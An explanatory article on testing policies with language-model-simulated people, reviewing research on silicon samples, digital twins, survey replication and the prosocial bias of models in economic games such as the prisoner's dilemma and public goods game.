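# Testing policies and institutions on simulated people who behave better than real ones

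## How are simulated people used to test policies and institutions?

Policy simulation with language models means testing a message, a tax, a market or a set of rules on an artificial population before using it with real people. Social scientists have built artificial populations for decades. In the older technique, agent-based modeling, a programmer has to write out how each person decides. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out that this limits the technique to behavior researchers already understand well. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, needs only a description in words to simulate a person. A simulated person (or simulated agent) is a language model instructed to answer or act as a human participant would. A silicon sample is a set of simulated people that replaces a human sample in a survey or experiment.

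A made-up case shows what can go wrong. Suppose a welfare agency is choosing between two ways to run a $200 hardship grant. Under the light scheme, claimants state their own income and staff check almost nothing, which costs $5 a claim. Under the strict scheme, staff check payslips and bank statements, which costs $20 a claim and, for simplicity, catches every false claim. The agency tests both schemes on 1,000 simulated claimants, 20 of whom make false claims. The light scheme costs $9,000 ($4,000 in false claims and $5,000 in administration), while the strict scheme costs $20,000. The agency therefore picks the light scheme and opens it to the public.

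If 50 in every 1,000 real claimants cheat, the light scheme costs $15,000, so the forecast was off but the choice was still right. If 120 cheat, it costs $29,000 and the agency should have chosen the strict scheme. Misjudging how well a rule works is called a level error. Picking the wrong rule among several is a ranking error, which is usually more expensive. Both errors come from prosocial bias, the amount by which simulated people are more cooperative, generous or honest than humans in the same task. The bias can be negative, in which case the agency would pay for more checking than it needs.

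Such tests appeal to governments because they can be run in an afternoon, and the alternative is often no test at all. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes how the UK's Ministry of Justice launched a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry paid 21 private companies by results, although nobody could attribute the reoffending figures to any one company. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

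### Simulated economic agents

The best-known statement of the idea in economics is *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, by Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023). They call the language model *Homo silicus*, by analogy with *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of textbook models. An economist gives *Homo economicus* money, information and preferences, and deduces what it would do. With *Homo silicus*, the economist writes these into a prompt and runs the model to find out.

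Horton and colleagues give two reasons to think that simulated people can reveal something about real ones. Developers build language models to respond to text much as a person would, and the training data contain an enormous amount of writing in which people haggle, complain about prices and decide how many hours to work, along with much of published social science. Horton and colleagues acknowledge that including published research also has a drawback, because a model that has memorized a famous experiment can reproduce its result without simulating anybody.

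One experiment by Horton and colleagues starts from a 1986 survey in which people judged a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. The researchers put the question to GPT-4 under six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and with four new prices between $16 and $100, collecting 100 answers for each combination. The left-leaning personas always condemned the original increase, the conservative and libertarian ones were more forgiving, and steeper increases were generally judged more harshly. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical, which would be unlikely among 100 real people, even if they shared the same politics. The researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a firm whose software runs such simulations. They recommend simulations mainly for piloting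 and say that results still need confirmation with humans.

### The steps of a simulated test

The tester first chooses a language model. A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training, which includes training on human preferences and on reasoning, then turns it into an assistant. The models that most people know are post-trained, and testers mostly use these because they follow instructions. The simulated claimant is therefore usually played by a model that its developer trained to be a helpful assistant.

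Next, testers give the model a persona prompt, which describes the person it is to play, such as their age, job and views. The prompt can be one line ("You are a libertarian") or a long interview with a real person. To simulate a whole population, testers often draw ages, incomes and occupations from census data.

Then the tester writes down the rules and the permitted actions. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's actions or reports into outcomes, such as an auction, a tax schedule or an audit scheme. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever others do. The light grant scheme above is not strategy-proof, because a claimant can get $200 by lying about income. Whether a simulation can show this depends on which actions the tester permits. A simulated claimant who may only answer "apply" or "do not apply" cannot lie about income, even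 if its persona is dishonest.

The computer then sends each simulated person the rules and their persona, collects the decisions, and repeats the exercise, often over many rounds in which the agents see what happened before. The tester runs the same population under each rival rule, adds up the decisions into a total, such as money spent or a measure of welfare, and compares the totals.

### Games that serve as a yardstick

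When no country has tried a policy, researchers have no real response to compare with the simulated one. They instead compare the simulated behavior with human benchmarks, which are published results from human participants. Many of the benchmarks for cooperation and generosity come from a few simple games that volunteers play for money.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate.

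The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Say four players have $20 each and may put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. If everyone puts in everything, the pot grows from $80 to $128 and each player takes home $32. If one player keeps the $20 while the other three contribute fully, the pot grows from $60 to $96, each share is $24, and that player leaves with $44. Each dollar contributed returns only 40 cents to the giver, so a purely selfish player gives nothing, and four such players end with $20 each. A free rider benefits from a shared good but contributes little or nothing to it. A conditional cooperator contributes if others do and stops when they stop, so a few free riders can cause contributions to fall across the whole group.

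In the dictator game, a player receives a sum of money and chooses how much, if any, to give to a stranger, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, and then both get nothing. A selfish stranger would accept any positive amount, so a rejection shows that the stranger will give up money to punish an unfair split.

In the trust game, the first player sends some money to a second, and the experimenter triples it. The second player then chooses how much, if any, to return. The amount sent measures the first player's trust, and the amount returned measures the second player's trustworthiness.

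Humans usually behave somewhere between pure selfishness and full cooperation in these games. A simulated player's behavior depends heavily on the prompt. When Horton and colleagues ran simple dictator games, a model told to care only about equity chose equal outcomes, one told to care about efficiency chose the largest total, and one told to be self-interested chose what was best for itself. Without any such instruction, some models chose the efficient option and others tended to be selfish. A tester who leaves social preferences out of the prompt therefore gets the chosen model's default preferences, not a neutral population.

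### The LLM Economist

Income tax is a harder test than a one-shot game because people adapt to it. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) built a small economy in which one language model sets the tax rates and 100 simulated workers respond. All the agents in the main experiments run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model that Meta released in 2024.

Each worker has a fixed skill level, in effect an hourly wage, drawn from a distribution that the researchers fitted to the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. Each also has a persona that a language model wrote from demographic statistics, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success or a 45-year-old teacher who sees taxes as a civic duty. At every step, each worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Income before tax is skill times hours, $z = s \times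 l$. The program collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among all the workers.

In the simpler version of the model, a worker's well-being, or utility, follows a standard formula:

$$u = \frac{\hat{z}^{\,1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - \psi\, l^{\delta}$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is income after tax and rebate, $\eta$ sets how quickly extra money loses its value, and the last term is the burden of working $l$ hours. A second version subtracts a penalty whenever the worker is dissatisfied with the tax. The language model, playing the worker, determines whether the worker is satisfied. The entrepreneur, for example, reports being satisfied after calculating that it keeps 68% of the next dollar it earns, above its target of 65%.

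The planner is another instance of the model. It receives the distribution of incomes and utilities, its recent welfare scores and the best tax schedule so far, and can change the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The new rates apply for a "tax year" of 128 steps, long enough for the workers to settle on new hours before the planner changes the rates again. Social welfare is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's pre-tax income. A unit of utility for someone earning $20,000 therefore counts five times as much as one for someone earning $100,000.

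With the satisfaction penalty and the seven US federal brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare 93% above its level under the actual 2024 federal rates. The planner flattened the four lowest brackets and cut the top rate by five points. The researchers also searched a grid of small changes to the schedule, as a stand-in for economist Emmanuel Saez's optimal-tax formula, and this raised welfare by 114%.

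The 93% gain is real for this simulated population, but nobody knows whether it would carry over to another. Karten and colleagues computed the welfare of every tax schedule, including the federal one, on the same kind of simulated worker that the planner had learned from. The workers' skill levels come from census data, but their responses to a tax come from Llama and the utility formula, with no human data on how people change their hours. The choice of model also matters. In a separate comparison, the Llama economy reached 90% of the maximum welfare, while the GPT-4o economy reached 98%.

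The larger limitation for studying cheating is the set of actions available to workers. A worker can choose its hours and, in one variant, vote for a new planner, but it can't hide income. Suppose a plumber earns $50 an hour and works 40 hours. A real plumber might invoice $1,500 and take the other $500 in cash. The simulation taxes the full $2,000, because it calculates income as wage times hours and the worker never files a return. A tax schedule that would drive half the building trade into cash payments can therefore score the same as one that would not. The limitations that Karten and colleagues list include fixed skills, instant adjustment of hours and reliance on one small model, but not evasion.

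These workers have little room to be generous, because the formula in the simpler version is selfish and the prompts coach each worker to raise its own utility. Generosity can still affect the satisfaction verdict, where a model that plays a more contented taxpayer than the real one raises the score of whatever schedule it faces. In the voting variant, some workers acted at another's expense. Two workers in a society of three kept electing each other as planner and left the third with about 25% less utility.

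### Who runs such tests in 2026

Most of the uses that governments and companies describe in public are simpler than this, and much of the work is testing messages. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has built a tool called Echo that lets officials paste in a draft announcement and see how a set of personas might react. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, explains that the personas are based on transcripts of real focus groups. One trial used a sample Budget announcement of a $2 billion top-up to a scheme that co-funds pay rises for lower-wage workers. The persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost and the regulatory burden, and a "critical intellectual" asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. The agency calls the output "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants to use it to sharpen focus groups without reducing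 their number. Commercial firms sell a similar service. Y Combinator's *Artificial Societies* describes a start-up that simulates how investors or "policy influencers" react to a company's communications.

Forecasting what the public thinks is a different use of simulated people, because someone may believe the resulting number. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, Axios cited "findings" on public trust in doctors and nurses from the simulation company Aaru that turned out to involve no real respondents. Aaru also got its forecast of the 2024 US election wrong, as Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026) notes. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between groups on ordinary survey questions. Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher interviewed about election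 campaigns in Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), would not use synthetic focus groups to find out what voters think. He accepts them for testing a message if the decision is small and reversible, but not for a decision like entering an alliance.

Few public sources describe using simulated people to test rules such as the grant scheme or the income tax. Aaru markets a product called Seraph to governments for "program design" and "policy sequencing", among other things. But the worked example in Aaru's *How a simulation works* is a grocery chain that asks 10,000 simulated shoppers per audience which claims and prices would make them try a store brand. Simile's *The Simulation Company* reports that leading companies use its agents to "test policy changes", but doesn't say whose policies. The Next Web (2026) reported that one of Simile's clients, the pharmacy chain CVS Health,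 used 400,000 simulated people in autumn 2025 to study how to get patients to take their medicine. That study concerns what people do, but few patients would gain by cheating.

Ben Warner, once Boris Johnson's chief adviser on data and now co-founder of the simulation firm Electric Twin, argues in Government Transformation's *Permission to go* that the UK Treasury could test measures on synthetic audiences, because testing them publicly would move markets. He also says selling to the British government is very hard, so for now this is more a proposal than a practice. Academic researchers tend to be warier. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026), written for a workshop on policy simulation, concludes that the simulated agents need more sophisticated methods before policymakers can rely on them. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations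 In Policy* (2026) opposes using simulations in consequential decisions without clear limits on how developers build, validate and deploy them.

Errors from prosocial bias are likely to be found sooner in some of these uses than in others. If an Echo persona is too polite about a Budget speech, officials miss an objection that the next focus group may well raise. If a forecast makes the public look better than it is, a later survey or election exposes the error. A simulation can also miss that a rule pays people to misreport, because the real claimant has $200 to gain from a false statement and the model playing the claimant has nothing to gain. The people who would exploit the rule may also have good reason to keep quiet, so the agency may not learn of its mistake for years.

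## How closely do simulated people match real ones in surveys and experiments?

Most tests of simulated people use surveys and experiments in which nobody gains by lying. That makes them easier than the hardship grant, and researchers have real answers to compare with the simulated ones. But a good match in one respect can hide a poor match in another. Suppose a clinic simulates its patients to find out whether text-message reminders would reduce missed appointments. The simulation has four separate things to get right:

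- The average: what share of appointments patients keep overall.
- The spread: whether everyone misses a few appointments, or a few people miss nearly all of theirs.
- The individual: which patients miss appointments.
- The effect of a change: how many more appointments patients keep because of the reminder.

### Survey answers

In the best-known early result, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early language model, the backstories of real respondents to a long-running US election survey and had it answer as each person would. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of this research, the simulated presidential votes had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the real ones across three elections, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. Votes are fairly easy to guess from a few facts about a person, though. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee,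 Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT personas from the 2016 and 2020 rounds of the same survey, asked about feelings toward social and political groups, and found that the simulated answers varied less than the real ones.

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, published a test of "digital twins", simulated people that each copy a particular individual. Its researchers gave a language model profiles of people, had it answer survey questions as their twins, and checked the results against high-quality opinion polls. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Smith also found that they exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

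A simulation can exaggerate the differences between groups and still get the average right. Suppose a city has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a new parking charge. A simulation in which 95% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans support it would correctly put overall support at 50%. But a mayor relying on it would expect a partisan fight, even though two in five people in each party disagree with their own party's majority.

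How well a simulation estimates an average seems to depend on how often pollsters have already asked the question. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested several industry methods for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points, and newer models didn't help. Elections are more favorable ground, because there is so much polling to learn from. In 14 Senate races in 2026, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by a typical 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in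 the 2026 Senate Elections?*

A model can also do well on an old question because it has memorized the results. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by making predictions before the real answers existed. They built a simulated copy of each of the 1,271 people who took the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using that person's background and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, then answered 22 questions that were new for 2026. The researchers registered the predictions in July 2026, before the survey went out to 1,161 residents.

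The predicted averages were fairly accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, half were within 0.06 of the real ones, and the correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of the questions was 0.71. Some errors were large. 64% of simulated residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, compared with 37.5% of real ones, and simulated residents went walking a few times a week, while real ones went a few times a month. The model also ranked the questions by how differently city and county residents would answer, almost as well as half of the real respondents predicted the other half.

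The simulation matched the spread of people's answers less well. The variance of the simulated answers averaged 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the real ones, and the simulation also predicted poorly which questions would divide people most (a correlation of 0.31, against 0.92 between two random halves of the human sample). Bafna and colleagues raised this correlation to 0.44 by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on answers from the 2025 survey, but its answers still varied too little.

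Too little variation in simulated people's choices matters more when people have to respond to each other. In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, Gao, Lee, Burtch and Fazelpour (2025) tested language models on a game in which two players each ask for an amount of money from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Nearly all the models and methods they tried failed to reproduce the distribution of human choices, for reasons ranging from the language of the prompt to the role it assigned.

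In this game, the average request is a poor guide to the best one. If all opponents ask for 18, the best request is 17, which earns 37 with the bonus. If half of them ask for 16 and half for 20, the average is still 18, but a request for 17 never earns the bonus. The best request is then 19, which earns 29 on average. In auctions and markets, too, the best choice depends on what other participants do, so a simulation with the right average but the wrong spread can lead a tester to the wrong conclusion about a rule.

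### Digital twins of individuals

One remedy for simulated people who vary too little is to tell the model more about each person. Park and colleagues (2024), whose work led to the company Simile, built simulated twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins matched participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when they took it again. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, object that the data aren't public and that outsiders can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

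Peng and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far. They started from a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each spent nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They created a simulated "twin" of each person by putting that person's complete answers into the prompt of GPT-4.1. They then invited the real people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. The twins answered the same questions, and the researchers compared each twin's answers with the real person's.

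On average, the twins were 75% accurate. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, so even random answers scored 63%. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5, for example, scores 83%. The same model scored 73% with no information about the person, and 75% with either 14 demographic facts or the full 500 answers. On the group averages, the twins were about as informative as a survey of ten real people.

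Correlation shows whether the twins at least put people in the right order. For example, if one person trusts hiring algorithms more than another does, the first person's twin should also trust them more than the second's. Here the 500 answers did help, raising the average correlation from about 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20. Peng and colleagues compare this with the correlation between height and intelligence. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best result was only 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with a different setting.

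Part of the problem is that individuals are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and even this model stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to that question, did as well as the conventional model trained on about 180 people's answers. That makes them useful when a survey of 180 people isn't feasible, but they are still far from reproducing an individual's answers.

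Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions. One is that the twins differed too little from one another. Their answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they copied. Another is stereotyping, as the twins' answers were closer to those of twins built from demographics alone than to those of the real individuals. A third is uneven accuracy across groups, with higher accuracy for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate.

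The remaining two distortions bear more directly on tests of rules. The first is a consistent slant in opinions. Compared with their originals, the twins were more likely to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. They were also less accurate on questions where one answer makes a person look good. The second is what Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. The twins tended to have perfect knowledge when a question had a correct answer, and they failed to show some well-known human biases. Simulated claimants who understand every rule will make a complicated benefit scheme look easier to use than it is, because real claimants may misread a form or not know the benefit exists.

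Two results suggest that some apparent successes come from memorized published findings. People often keep an option that was preselected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous published experiment but none in a new one designed by Peng and colleagues.

Richer information may help more than these results suggest. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* applies the same five tests to different simulations. The paper first appeared in 2024 and has since added a comparison with Peng and colleagues' twins. Simulations built from people's detailed accounts of themselves matched the participants more often than they matched the model's defaults, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found. Those built from a persona description still stereotyped strongly. What goes into the prompt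 therefore matters, and census-style personas produce the weaker simulations.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A simulation with a badly wrong average can still predict correctly what a change will do. Suppose that real patients keep 70% of their appointments without a reminder and 76% with one, while simulated patients keep 88% and 94%. The simulation is 18 points too high in both conditions, but the reminder adds 6 points in both populations. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the human results without and with the reminder, and $b$ is the bias, then

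$$(h_1 + b) - (h_0 + b) = h_1 - h_0.$$

The bias cancels only if it is the same in both conditions, and it might not be. If simulated patients already keep 97% of their appointments, no reminder can raise attendance by 6 percentage points. The model may also react more strongly than people do to the wording of a message, because the message is most of the information it has, whereas a real patient may never read it.

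The strongest evidence that models can predict effects comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different groups different texts and compare their answers. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The *Nature* version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of humans, and they remained good for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain all of their accuracy.

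But the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects, an error that correlation doesn't measure. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is three times too high. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the method on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Correlations there were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

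In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (November 2026), Zhu, Hu and colleagues extended this to people who discuss a decision before making it. They reran three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. The first tested whether people take more risks when a choice is about lives lost rather than lives saved. The second tested whether deaths in a military incident make people more likely to think the other side acted on purpose. The third tested whether people rate a proposal lower because an adversary wrote it. The human data came from 760 individuals, 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which advisers counseled a leader.

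Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o play each group member, using a persona from the original survey. The agents discussed the scenario in rounds, then each made a private decision. For individuals, the simulation matched the human result in all three experiments, including the finding that an adversary's authorship made no clear difference. For groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. In four of the six, they also agreed on whether the effect was statistically clear. The simulation matched people best in the risk experiment, but that experiment is a textbook example that must have appeared many times in GPT-4o's training data.

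Agreement on direction did not extend to the size of the effects or to how much group members disagreed. In two of the three experiments, the simulated members ended up closer together than the real ones. The simulation was also no use for predicting who responds most. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of an experiment and a personal characteristic, such as age or ideology. The human data showed a clear difference in six of these and the simulated data in eleven, with no overlap at all. (About five of 108 would show up by chance, so some of the human differences may not be real either.)

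Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) found weaker agreement in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. They rebuilt 12 classic human studies, including the trust, dictator and ultimatum games, and ran them on ten mostly small or inexpensive models. The simulated participants supported the same conclusion as the humans on an expected 36% to 59% of the statistical tests, depending on the model and prompt. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.29 on a measure of agreement in effect size, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what unrelated results would score.

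These results conflict with the correlation of 0.85 less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues penalize effects of the wrong size and include games in which players have to think about what somebody else will do. Most models scored lowest on these games. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a detailed backstory for each participant raised agreement from 0.50 to 0.67 on studies of individual reasoning but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 on the games. A tester who tuned the personas on survey questions could therefore make a simulated market less realistic without noticing.

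A model can also predict the average outcome correctly and still get an intervention's effect wrong. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) examines trials that measure the share of people vaccinated. Models without trial-specific training misjudged this share by up to 75 percentage points, and the effects they predicted varied erratically. Fine-tuning on data from a pilot brought the predicted vaccination rates into line with the real ones. But the predicted effects were no better than forecasts made without a model, because they copied the differences between groups in the pilot. For example, if a reminder really adds 2 points to the vaccination rate but the difference in a small pilot is 7 points by chance, a model that learns from the pilot will predict about 7.

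### What a policy test needs

A tester comparing several messages mainly needs to know the effect of each one, and often only how the effects rank. If five reminder texts cost the same, a clinic can send the one with the largest predicted effect, even if all the predictions are too high. The evidence for simulated people is strongest for this kind of comparison. However, studies of what people say in response to a text show less about what they will do, and the vaccination trials are a reason for caution.

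To choose between rules with different costs, an agency also needs to know the size of the effect. With the hardship grant, the light scheme is cheaper as long as fewer than 75 in 1,000 claims are false. Almost any simulation would correctly predict that lighter checks let more false claims through, but the agency has to know whether the number of false claims per 1,000 is above or below 75. A simulation that overestimates effects or gets the average wrong could get this wrong. Simulations predict the size of an effect much less reliably than its direction, although some human data can help correct their estimates.

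When an agency sets a budget, getting the average right matters more than matching individuals. The agency can work out the total cost without knowing which claimants will cheat, and errors about individuals can cancel out. Deciding whom to audit or which patients to phone does require predictions about individuals, and a correlation of 0.20 is far too weak for that.

Errors in spread are easy to overlook because a simulation can match the real average without matching the spread. In the public goods game, an average contribution of $10 could mean that everyone gives $10, or that half the players give $20 and half give nothing. In the second group, conditional cooperators see free riders and stop giving, so the two groups will behave differently in later rounds. The same problem arises when testing a rule that a small minority can exploit. Simulated people usually vary too little, so that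 minority may be missing from the test population even when the population's average is right.

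## Are simulated people more cooperative and generous than real ones?

Many simulated people are more cooperative and generous than real ones, but some are far less so, and the same model can be generous in one game and selfish in the next. Nearly all models lack the human mixture of givers and free riders, and most also lack the human tendency to cooperate less as a game goes on. Most of the experiments below give a model the rules and little or no persona, so they mainly measure its default behavior.

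### How people behave

| Game | Measure | Typical human result |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Share who cooperate | About 37% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, last round of a repeated game | Share who cooperate | 10% to 20% |
| Public goods game, ten rounds | Share of money contributed | About 50% at first, about 15% at the end |
| Dictator game | Share given away | About 28% |
| Ultimatum game | Share offered | About 40%, with 16% of offers rejected |
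| Trust game | Share sent, then share of the tripled sum returned | About 50%, then 37% |

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) give these figures, mostly from reviews that pool many experiments. Most of the volunteers were university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, so benefit claimants or taxpayers may behave differently.

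Small changes in the rules also greatly change how often people cooperate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses an experiment in which people played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Those who kept the same partner cooperated 56.1% of the time, while those whose partners changed cooperated 28.5% of the time. Comparing models with people is therefore fair only if both played by the same rules.

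The decline in the public goods game matters for policy because it shows how one free rider can ruin a scheme that starts well. Suppose three conditional cooperators each give $10 in the first round and afterwards give the average of what the other three players gave in the round before. The fourth player never gives anything. If $c_t$ is what each cooperator gives in round $t$, then

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + c_t + 0}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,c_t.$$

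Consider a public goods game with three conditional cooperators and one free rider, who never contributes. Each cooperator gives $10 in the first round and then matches the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round. The cooperators' contributions fall to $6.67 each in the second round, $4.44 in the third and 26 cents by the tenth. If a fourth conditional cooperator replaces the free rider, all four players give $10 every round. Real people don't follow the rule this exactly, and their contributions fall more slowly, but a test population without free riders can miss the decline entirely.

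### Games played once

The simplest comparison is a single prisoner's dilemma between strangers. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran it 100 times on each of eight models. Four were ordinary models, and the other four, from the same developers, were reasoning versions, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All eight also played the dictator game.

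| Model | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Gives in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 96% | 32% |
| People (benchmark) | About 37% | About 28% |

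In the prisoner's dilemma, models ranged from cooperating about 63 percentage points more often than people (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to about 37 points less often (DeepSeek-R1), and none came close to the human rate. A model's generosity also varies from game to game. DeepSeek-V3 gave away half its money in the dictator game but almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

DeepSeek-R1's dictators gave almost exactly the human average, but their gifts varied much less than people's. The standard deviation was only 4 percentage points, so nearly every one gave a little over a quarter of the money. Among real dictators, many give nothing and many give half.

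*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) found that one small model cooperated slightly less than people in one-shot games, while two others cooperated more. The study used 121 two-player games from an experiment with over 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. The visitors cooperated 48% of the time, which is higher than the usual 37% partly because cooperating is also the selfish choice in some of the games. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 40% of the time, and its rates across the games correlated closely with the visitors' rates (0.89). Qwen 2.5 cooperated 57% of the time and Mistral 72%.

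But the match took a lot of tuning. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they rewrote the instructions several times, led the model through the payoffs step by step, and used a second model to throw out answers with logical errors. Someone testing an untried rule has no human results to check such tuning against.

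### Generosity and trust

Ordinary models are also generous in other dictator-game experiments. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models ten times on each of ten wordings of the task. Most models usually split the money evenly, and otherwise tended to give away more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen was more often selfish.

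Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away a larger share as the sum grew, whereas people give a smaller one. Gemini was also far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", a difference in name that would hardly affect how much a person gives.

Results from the trust game are more mixed. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured how trustworthy 20 models predict other players will be by default. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what share the next player would return. They then generated five new exchanges from that answer and asked again, for 30 rounds. Each round passes on only five exchanges, so the starting examples soon stop affecting the answers, which settle on the model's default prediction.

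People return 37% on average. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that players would return less than people do. A simulated citizen with such low expectations might refuse to join a scheme that real citizens would trust. However, Yan and colleagues mainly measured how much models predict others will return, not how much the models would return themselves.

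Telling chatbots to be selfish can make them less generous than real people. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) covers an older generation of chatbots, including ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude. In its repeated trust game, chatbots with a selfish persona returned between 0% and 19% of what they received, while people returned 28%.

### SILICA: good starts, wrong endings

The broadest check against human benchmarks is SILICA, which Bin Tareaf released in August 2026. Its five tests are a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a ten-round public goods game, a set of one-shot bargaining games (ultimatum, dictator and trust), the 11-to-20 request game described earlier, and a game in which 24 agents have to agree on a name. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, played 9,115 runs in all. Before the first run, Bin Tareaf set how close a result had to be to the human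 benchmark to count as a match. For public goods contributions, measured as a share of the player's money, the margin was 10 percentage points.

Eight of eleven models matched people in the first round of the public goods game, but none did in the last. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and only one contributed less. In the prisoner's dilemma, no model's cooperation rate fell within the human range of 20% to 50%. The table shows six of the models.

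| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: first round | Public goods: last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7% | 50% | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
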